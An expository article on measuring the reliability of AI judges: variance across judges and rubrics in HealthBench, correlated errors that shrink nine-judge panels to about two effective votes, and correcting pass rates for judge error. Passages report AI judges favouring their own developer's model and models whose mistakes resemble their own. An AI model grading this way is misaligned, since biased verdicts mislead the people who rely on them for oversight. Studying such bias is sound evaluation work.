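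The check also covered only 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. Most of the 48,562 criteria apply to a single conversation, and a judge may grade the two kinds differently. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested another judge, Gemma-4-31B, on the same physician verdicts. Gemma's macro F1 was 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. But Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the consensus ones, so no single correction would make the two judges' scores comparable. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge has graded them all.

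Smaller samples can give a different ranking of AI judges and physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, compared them on 52 of the English conversations. The AI judges' agreement scores were 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 with one another.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of the physicians' disagreement. When a conversation lacked important information or its wording was ambiguous, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases. When the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations without uncertainty. Clearer conversations would therefore probably reduce disagreement, but missing information and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of its variation. Neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explains much of the rest. Individual physicians may also grade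 inconsistently, but this can't be measured because no physician graded the same case twice.

### Thousands of criteria, far fewer independent observations

The 95% interval should treat each conversation as one observation, as with DROP's questions about a shared passage, because the criteria for one conversation all apply to the same reply. A reply that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will probably fail the criteria for calling an ambulance, for naming the warning signs and for advising against waiting until morning. If conversation scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval is 1.96 × 30/√5,000, or plus or minus 0.8 points. Treating the 48,562 criteria as independent items, with 60% of them met, would give only plus or minus 0.4 points. With the same standard deviation of 30 points, the 525 tasks of HealthBench Professional give plus or minus 2.6 points.

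The physicians' 60,896 verdicts overlap in the same way, because they cover only 3,671 conversations and 34 criteria. For its test of Gemma, *MeditronFO* resampled whole conversations, which gave an interval of 0.692 to 0.705. This interval accounts for the choice of conversations but not the choice of consensus criteria, and a different set of criteria could have given a result outside it.

### Five sources of uncertainty

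The interval of plus or minus 0.8 reflects only the choice of conversations. A rubric score can also change for four other reasons:

- The system may give a different reply to the same conversation.
- The judge may give a different verdict on the same reply.
- Another judge may be stricter or more lenient.
- Another wording of the rubric may reward different things.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for combining such sources. A simplified version, with a term for the rubric's wording in place of Messing's term for the wording of prompts, is

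variance of the score = C/n + A/(n × k) + G/(n × k × j × g) + J/j + W/w

The capital letters are variances: C between conversations, A between replies to the same conversation, G between repeated gradings of the same reply, J between the average scores that different judges would give, and W between the average scores under different rubric wordings. The lowercase letters are counts of conversations (n), replies per conversation (k), judges (j), gradings of each reply by each judge (g), and rubric wordings (w). Messing's full formula also has terms for interactions, such as when a judge is harsh only on certain items.

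The first three terms shrink as the number of conversations grows, but the last two do not, because a lenient judge is lenient in all 5,000 conversations and a shared feature of the rubrics affects them all. W covers only such shared features, such as the instructions the physicians followed. The peculiarities of individual rubrics average out over many conversations, as does the difficulty of individual questions.

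If the average scores from all suitable judges had a standard deviation of 3 points, the variance with one judge would be 30²/5,000 + 3²/1 = 9.18, ignoring the smaller terms. The standard error would be 3.03 points, and the interval would be plus or minus 5.9 points.

| Conversations | Judges | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | choice of judge ignored | ±0.8 |
| 5,000 | 1 | ±5.9 |
| 50,000 | 1 | ±5.9 |
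| 5,000 | 3 | ±3.5 |
| 500 | 3 | ±4.3 |

Grading ten times as many conversations does not visibly change the interval. Three judges each grading the same 500 conversations give a narrower interval than one judge grading 5,000, with less than a third of the total grading.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variance in single HealthBench verdicts to differences in the physicians' general leniency, but even this small share can matter. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in the share of criteria a physician passes. If one physician had graded everything, these differences alone would have made the interval plus or minus 13 points. With the grading spread evenly over 186 physicians, they contribute less than one point.

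Estimating J requires grades from several judges, and the estimate is rough when there are only a few. If the average scores from three judges have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.6 to 19 points, assuming judges' averages are normally distributed. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found no earlier systematic study of how much HealthBench scores vary between judges.

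The judge term is unnecessary if the goal is to estimate the score that GPT-4.1 in particular would give. A developer who compares successive versions of a model using the same judge can leave it out, because the judge's general leniency cancels in the difference between their scores. The term belongs in the interval when readers will take the score as a measure of medical quality, as most will.

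### Why coverage falls as data grow

In the illustration, an interval that ignores the choice of judge becomes less trustworthy as the test grows, because it narrows around a value other than the average over all suitable judges. It would contain that average about 83% of the time with 100 conversations, 58% with 500, and only 22% with 5,000.

Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbot answers and vote for the better one. Three AI judges scored 4,676 of these comparisons, each with five wordings of the prompt. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the truth, then built ordinary 95% intervals from one combination at a time. These intervals contained the average about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Messing's wider intervals contained it at least 95%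 of the time at every sample size. Because the average comes from AI verdicts, the experiment shows the effect of leaving out the choice of judge and prompt, but not whether the judges were right.

How much the judge matters depends on the task. Messing also had three judges grade 141 replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, either overall or on particular items and prompts, accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. Repeated grading accounted for less than 0.5%, so an interval based only on repeated grading would have missed nearly all the uncertainty. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

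Messing calculates that using three judges with three prompt wordings each would cut the standard error on the safety benchmark by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single grading. Using five wordings and grading everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. These percentages come from a small sample built on 36 prompts. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work.

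### Writing the rubric again

Physicians wrote each HealthBench rubric once, so the data can't show how much the scores would differ if other physicians had written them. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues measured this kind of variation for software repairs in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026). An AI agent read the code and the description of a problem and wrote a rubric of about ten weighted criteria. An AI judge then scored proposed repairs by the weighted share of criteria they met.

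The team generated three separate rubrics for each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also had the judge grade the same repairs five times with one fixed rubric. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation for a task was 0.0814 between rubrics, about four times the 0.0200 between repeated gradings. The ranking of four repairs per task also varied more between rubrics, with a rank correlation of about 0.74, compared with 0.96 between repeated gradings.

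A test score averaged over many tasks is much less sensitive to the rubrics. If the rubrics for different tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 8 points per task shrinks to 0.8 points in the average over 100 tasks. In the formula, this variation is part of the differences between conversations, not part of W. Consistent with this, Gerek and colleagues found that a repair that passed the software tests outscored one that failed them 82% to 84% of the time with each of the three sets of rubrics. A score for a single task, or a comparison of replies graded with different rubrics, needs a wider interval.

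AI-written rubrics for code may vary more or less than physicians' rubrics for medical advice. To find out, someone would need to have a second group of physicians write new rubrics for a sample of the same conversations without seeing the originals.

### When judges share a rubric

Agreement also depends on the rubric. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade writing by two AI models on up to 100 tasks. When each judge wrote its own rubric for each task, the average correlation between their scores was about 0.24. When the judges had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under them, the correlation rose to about 0.62. Sharing a complete rubric did not consistently raise it further.

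Song and colleagues conclude that much of the agreement between AI judges is an illusion created by the shared rubric. They argue that judges rely on surface qualities such as formatting and a confident tone. In one example, Claude and Gemini both gave more than 9 out of 10 to an AI-written investor pitch for a tutoring company in China, a kind of business the country had banned in 2021. When the judges first had to recall relevant facts and write their own rubrics, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

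A simpler explanation for the rise from 0.24 to 0.62 is that judges with different rubrics are measuring different things. If one physician grades a reply for accuracy and another for kindness, a low correlation between their grades does not show that either is unreliable. A shared rubric would raise the correlation by giving them the same task. A rubric is meant to define the task, and the resulting agreement is not false merely because it depends on that definition.

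The data fit both explanations because Song and colleagues had no human grades or other reference labels. An edit test like that of Chen and colleagues could distinguish between them. If judges with a shared rubric still agreed while missing an inserted error, their consensus would be false. The tutoring example suggests that this happens, but one example doesn't show how often.

It is safer to treat any agreement figure as applying only to the rubric the evaluators used. GPT-4.1 and the physicians in HealthBench's check judged the same criteria, so the macro F1 of 0.709 measures agreement on whether replies met those criteria. It does not measure whether other physicians would have chosen the same criteria or given them the same points.

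### Four AI judges and two clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) compared judges and clinicians on a single criterion, whether a reply handled missing information appropriately. The study took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50. A reply was appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed uncertainty or asked a clarifying question, and inappropriate if it answered confidently as though nothing were missing.

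The same four models then judged all 200 replies. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.65, using a version of the statistic for more than two evaluators. The pass rates they gave were 84% from GPT-5.5, 81% from Opus, 76% from Gemini and 72% from Grok. The standard deviation of these rates is about 5 points, so the 3 points assumed in the illustration above is not extreme.

Two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. One passed 52% and the other 70%. They agreed on 74% of the replies, with a kappa of 0.47. The table shows each judge's pass rate on the same 50 replies and how far it was above or below each clinician's, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

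| Judge | Pass rate | Minus stricter clinician | Minus more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 (18 to 46) | +14 (4 to 26) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 (13 to 42) | +10 (−2 to 22) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 (6 to 35) | +2 (−13 to 18) |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 (2 to 27) | −4 (−18 to 9) |

All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and the interval for each difference excludes zero. Only GPT-5.5 clearly differed from the more lenient clinician. These results are evidence that AI judges can be more lenient than a strict clinician, but not that they are more lenient than clinicians in general.

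Averaging the judges would not have removed the gap. Their average pass rate was 75.5%, and the differences between judges give a standard error of about 4 points, or a rough interval of 68% to 83%. That interval includes the more lenient clinician's 70% but not the stricter one's 52%. The variance formula does not account for leniency that all the judges share. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges passed.

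Afrasyab suggests that the 18-point gap between the clinicians may come from different but defensible policies rather than an error by either one. One clinician may want a system to ask for the missing facts before it gives any advice, while another may accept conditional safety advice that mentions the uncertainty. If so, a developer such as OpenAI has to choose a policy before it can say how lenient a judge is.

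The choice of judge also affected the comparison between models. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, its own rate of overconfident replies was 14%, the second lowest. The other three judges put its rate at 30%, and it ranked third on the average of all four judges. Some of this difference arises because GPT-5.5 is generally a lenient judge. After Afrasyab adjusted for that, judges still tended to favour their own developer's model, but the effect for GPT-5.5 alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

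The study has several weaknesses. The 50 conversations were the first in the file rather than a random sample, and the 50 replies the clinicians graded came from only 33 of them. Afrasyab, a physician, reviewed those 33 shortened messages and found that 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 could still be answered, and 7 were requests such as rewriting a text, for which the criterion made little sense. On the 28 replies where a clinical question had clearly lost important information, the gap between the judges and the human majority widened from 21 to 29 points. However, that majority included Afrasyab, who also chose the 28 replies.

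With about 200 replies, the intervals in the table would be half as wide. Finding out whether 52% or 70% is closer to the usual clinical standard would take many more than two clinicians, however large the sample of replies.

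## Nine AI judges that carried about two independent votes

Averaging the verdicts of Afrasyab's four medical judges did not remove their shared leniency. Evaluators still often take the majority verdict of several AI judges because they expect different models to make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far this was true of nine judges.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

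The mathematical case for panels goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same chance, above 50%, of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the panel grows (in steps of two, to avoid ties). For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority in a panel of three is right when all three voters are (0.7³ = 34.3%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), which totals 78.4%. With nine voters, the majority is right 90.1% of the time.

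The theorem requires the judges' errors to be independent, meaning that one judge's mistake on a question doesn't make another judge more likely to get it wrong. Good judges can still agree often, because they are often right. If nine judges always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as any one of them.

### From correlated errors to effective votes

Kohli had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, label 1,000 items from each of three collections in which every item already had labels from 100 people. Kohli used the most common human label as the reference. In two collections, MNLI and SNLI, the evaluator reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the third, AlphaNLI, the evaluator picks the more plausible of two explanations.

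To see how much nine votes are worth, count each judge's error on an item as 1 and each correct label as 0. If these values have variance v for every judge, and correlation φ between any two judges, the share of k judges who err on an item has variance

(v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy:

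effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for clustered samples. It treats judges who share errors much as Miller's correction treats questions that share a passage.

On MNLI, the average correlation over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, with a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.31. The judges were wrong on 32% of items on average. Two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 11% of items, but with a correlation of 0.391 both are wrong on about 19%.

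Adding more judges of the same kind would barely increase the number of effective votes, which approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here, as k grows. Five judges have 1.95 effective votes, and a hundred would have 2.52.

### The panel against its best member

Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if the judges had made their usual mistakes independently. Each simulated judge had its own rates of confusing one label with another, which Kohli set separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. This partly accounts for items that are hard for everyone. Kohli ran the same analysis on 1,000 of RewardBench's paired answers.

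| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel's accuracy fell well short of the theorem's prediction every time, and it beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in a thousand. It did better against its average member, whose accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%. The comparison with the average matters to a team without reference labels, which can't know which judge is best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A majority vote protects such a team from picking a poor judge.

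Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly lowered the number of effective votes on MNLI, to 1.94.

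### When all nine judges agreed

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises readers to treat a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items. They were right on 290 and wrong on 29, an accuracy of 90.9% with a 95% interval of about 87% to 94%.

Nine independent judges who are each right 68% of the time would seldom all err on the same item, and would even more rarely all choose the same wrong label. Kohli estimates that their unanimous verdicts would be 99.99% accurate, or wrong once in 10,000, whereas the actual judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong once in eleven.

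Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. The majority was right on only 63.1% of the 681 items where at least one judge dissented. Having people recheck those items could have corrected about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 would have stayed in the score because the judges were unanimous on them.

The judges' shared errors also leaned toward "contradiction". All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though they didn't always choose the same wrong label. In about half of these errors, a judge called a pair of sentences contradictory when people did not, although only 16.5% of the items had "contradiction" as their reference label. This bias would carry over into an estimate of how often texts contradict each other, just as the earlier pair of evaluators' preference for fluent answers biased their score.

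Error rates among unanimous verdicts can be higher still on harder material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that 13.4% to 22.3% of unanimous AI answers to medical exam questions were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79.0% on a fourth, much harder one. Telling the models to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 consensus answers. Showing them retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Counter-evidence is therefore useful for choosing which unanimous answers to check, but it left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

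### Why weighting the votes hardly helped

Weighting each judge's vote by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, so their weights were similar, and the five weakest judges together still outweighed the four strongest, by 3.30 to 2.78. The weights could only break ties, which occurred on 11 items.

Another method, by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, needs no reference labels. It estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, assuming that errors are independent given the true label. When judges share a mistake, the method tends to treat the shared answer as correct and rate the dissenting judge as less accurate. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. On AlphaNLI, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent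 judges.

Kohli also tried weights that penalise judges for sharing errors. These closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%, lower than that of a simple majority vote. No weighting can correct an item that every judge gets wrong.

### Whether the shared errors are really errors

The reference label is what most people chose, but people often disagreed. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had a label that at least 80% of people picked. If 55 people say the first sentence implies the second and 35 say it leaves the matter open, a judge who sides with the 35 is marked wrong for a reasonable reading. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of people had given the panel's answer. Some of the 29 unanimous "errors" are therefore probably defensible, and the 90.9% should not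 be read as the accuracy of unanimous verdicts on questions of fact.

This weakens the evidence about how often the judges were wrong more than the evidence that they tend to be wrong on the same items. On the 179 items with clear human majorities, the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave the lowest number of effective votes, although a shared preference for the first answer may account for part of that.

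Shared difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Items can also be hard for models in ways that people do not notice, but that would not make the panel more useful, because its judges would still err on the same items.

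Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three collections, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours people because their majority defines the right answer, so only the models are marked wrong for a misreading that most of their group shares. The estimates for people also come from random draws from the pooled labels, not from actual panels.

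In a later study, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label items from the same three collections. By Kohli's measure, the panel had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The team then compared the percentage of judges choosing each label with the percentage of people choosing it, which treats minority readings as legitimate instead of reducing people's labels to a single right answer. The panel was worth somewhat more on this comparison, coming about as close to the human percentages as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would.

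### Shared errors among other models

Kohli's judges mostly classified sentences, which is not how most evaluators use a panel, so evidence from other tasks matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

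Some of this agreement comes from flaws in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer and found that flaws in the test sometimes explained the agreement.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, across 130 models, that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. They then had nine models judge other models' answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the team adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions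 of the questions. A panel of similar judges would favour the same models.

Newer judges show the same pattern when they apply rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three AI judges from 2026 with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. On the 84 rating-scale items where Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the AI judges gave the same answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so here too some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. Combining the judges' verdicts never significantly improved on the most accurate single judge.

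Asking one model several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model. For the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Where panels do help

The best-known argument for panels is *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). They replaced GPT-4 with three smaller models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, at a seventh to an eighth of the cost. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table shows kappa with human graders on three sets of questions.

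| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but the panel also beat its best member on two of the three sets, though by small margins. A likelier explanation is that the judges had the reference answer in front of them and did not need to know the facts. Their remaining errors may therefore be mostly individual slips, which a majority vote removes. Part of GPT-4's deficit also came from its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

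Panels also do well when models solve a problem themselves and wrong answers can take many forms. In Liu's *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the task was to select one of 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The consensus of several models was correct on 56.7% of the problems, compared with 36.7% for the most common answer from a single model. The models never all agreed on the same wrong answer to these problems, but they did on 3% of GPQA Diamond questions and 14.3% of the ten-option questions in MMLU-Pro. Pass-or-fail grading is the worst case because there is only one way to be wrong, so judges who misgrade the same answer always agree.

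Disagreement within a panel is useful because it can flag answers that people also disagree about. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges graded answers to riddles from dozens of cultures. When the judges disagreed, two native speakers also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. The judges' agreement was less trustworthy because they shared about two thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that native speakers had rejected.

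### What to report about a panel

A report that gives a panel's agreement rate should include at least three other figures, including the accuracy of the majority vote and of each judge against reference labels. A single judge may be as accurate as the panel for a ninth of the cost. The report should also give the source of the labels and how often the people who made them disagreed.

The second is the average correlation between the judges' errors, together with the number of judges. Kohli suggests caution when the effective votes are fewer than half the nominal ones, but this rule penalises large panels. With a correlation of 0.39, three judges meet this threshold with 1.7 effective votes and nine miss it with 2.2, although the nine provide more information. The correlation is easier to compare between panels and also helps in choosing members. Li and colleagues took panels of the five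 or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with less accurate but less redundant models, which raised the majority's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and tested the replacements on the same items, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

The third is accuracy when the judges are unanimous, with the number of such items. The people who supply reference labels therefore have to grade a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items. If a third of 300 items are unanimous and about 91% of those verdicts are right, the 95% interval for that accuracy is roughly plus or minus 6 points, which is narrow enough to distinguish an error rate of one in eleven from one in 10,000.

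## Correcting a pass rate given by an imperfect AI judge

A calibration set, in which people and an AI judge grade the same answers, shows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. An evaluator can then remove the average effect of those mistakes from the score, even without knowing which of the judge's other verdicts are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

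### How a judge's errors change the pass rate

The method needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The pass rate to expect from the judge follows the same formula as the one given earlier for human graders:

expected pass rate = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

In Lee and colleagues' main example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it rejects one in ten correct answers and accepts three in ten wrong answers.

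| True accuracy | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

The pass rate is too high for weak models, because the judge sees many wrong answers that it could mistakenly accept, and too low for strong models, because it sees many correct answers that it could mistakenly reject. The errors cancel at an accuracy of 75%, where the judge wrongly accepts 7.5% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 7.5%.

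Differences between models also shrink. Accuracies of 40% and 90% are 50 points apart, but the judge's pass rates are only 30 points apart. The difference is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here and which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

### The correction, worked through

Solving the equation for accuracy gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

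accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 540 of 1,000 answers. In a calibration set of 100 answers that people graded correct and 100 that they graded wrong, the judge passed 90 of the correct answers and rejected 70 of the wrong ones. The corrected accuracy is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.6, or 40%.

The interval has to allow for chance error in all three inputs:

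variance = [P/n + (1 − accuracy)² × W/m₀ + accuracy² × C/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. P, W and C are the usual variances for a single pass-or-fail result: pass rate × (1 − pass rate), specificity × (1 − specificity) and sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity). With the numbers above, the variance is

(0.000248 + 0.000756 + 0.000144) / 0.36 ≈ 0.00319

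The standard error is 5.6 points, so the corrected result is 40% plus or minus 11 points. Applying the ordinary formula to the raw pass rate would have given 54% plus or minus 3 points. About two thirds of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which used only 100 wrong answers. Having the judge grade 100,000 answers instead of 1,000 would therefore narrow the interval only to plus or minus 10 points.

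Rogan and Gladen's original interval allowed for uncertain error rates, but it performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of human-graded answers, makes a similar adjustment to the pass rate, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. In the example, this version changes the interval from 29%–51% to 28%–51%.

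### Why 78% agreement does not reveal the bias

If 40% of the answers are correct, this judge agrees with the human graders on 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70%, or 78% of them. Judges with the same agreement can give very different pass rates. A judge with 78% agreement would pass 62% of the answers if all its errors were accepting wrong answers, 18% if they were all rejecting correct answers, and the true 40% if they were evenly split between the two.

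Agreement can also be a poor guide to choosing a judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety policy. The first judge was right on 85% of the responses and caught 76% of the violations. The second was right on 90% but caught only 57% of the violations. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge because its J is higher, 0.61 against 0.49, which means its scores preserve more of a real difference between models.

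But the first judge also flags more responses, so its rates vary more by chance. At this rate of violations, the two effects nearly cancel, and the judges would detect a small difference between models about equally well. A high J is still valuable if the evaluator plans to apply the correction, because the formula divides by J.

### Simulations and a test on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues simulated the judge in the example grading models at 21 levels of true accuracy, from 0 to 100%. Each simulation used 1,000 test answers and 200 human-graded ones, and they repeated it 10,000 times. The corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level. At all but a few levels, the ordinary interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it.

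They then used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred each of six older chatbots to an opponent. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. In each of 100 trials, a random 10% of the human votes served as the calibration set. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six chatbots. Its intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials.

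Removing bias did not always improve the ranking. This table shows the share of trials in which all six chatbots were in the right order.

| Judge | Raw win rates | Corrected win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked the chatbots well, and with few human votes the correction mostly added noise. The correction became worthwhile only when the calibration set was four times as large.

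### Weak judges and small calibration sets

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 in the worked example, J would be 0.2 and the result would be 40% plus or minus 38 percentage points. When J is zero, the formula fails. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a test that comes out positive equally often for sick and healthy people gives no information about how many are sick.

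Real judges can come close to this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. When the opponent was Qwen3-235B, J was only 0.14 for both judges. With 41 to 49 human votes per comparison for calibration, the corrected 90% intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide. Other methods, including a version of prediction-powered inference, gave valid intervals of 27 to 30 points. Counting the human votes in the calibration set, without using a judge, would have given intervals of about 25 points, so the judges added little or no precision.

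A calibration set can also be too small to estimate one of the two error rates, even if it is large overall. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film collection MovieLens, people had found only three items that were not in the catalogue, so the estimate of specificity was based on three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

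Impossible results can have other causes. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to 35 figures for AI judges, and 30 came out above 100%. Chance error is an unlikely explanation, because for 28 of those 30 the whole 95% interval was above 100%. It is more likely that the figures were the judges' accuracy rates, when the formula requires a pass rate. If a judge is right 85% of the time both on answers that should pass and on answers that should fail, entering 85% as the pass rate gives 0.70 / 0.70, or 100%, regardless of how good the answers are.

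The method works better with a strong judge and enough labels of both kinds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a J of 0.84. The interval also accounted for clustering of pairs within papers. The correction still assumed that the judge's error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs it graded.

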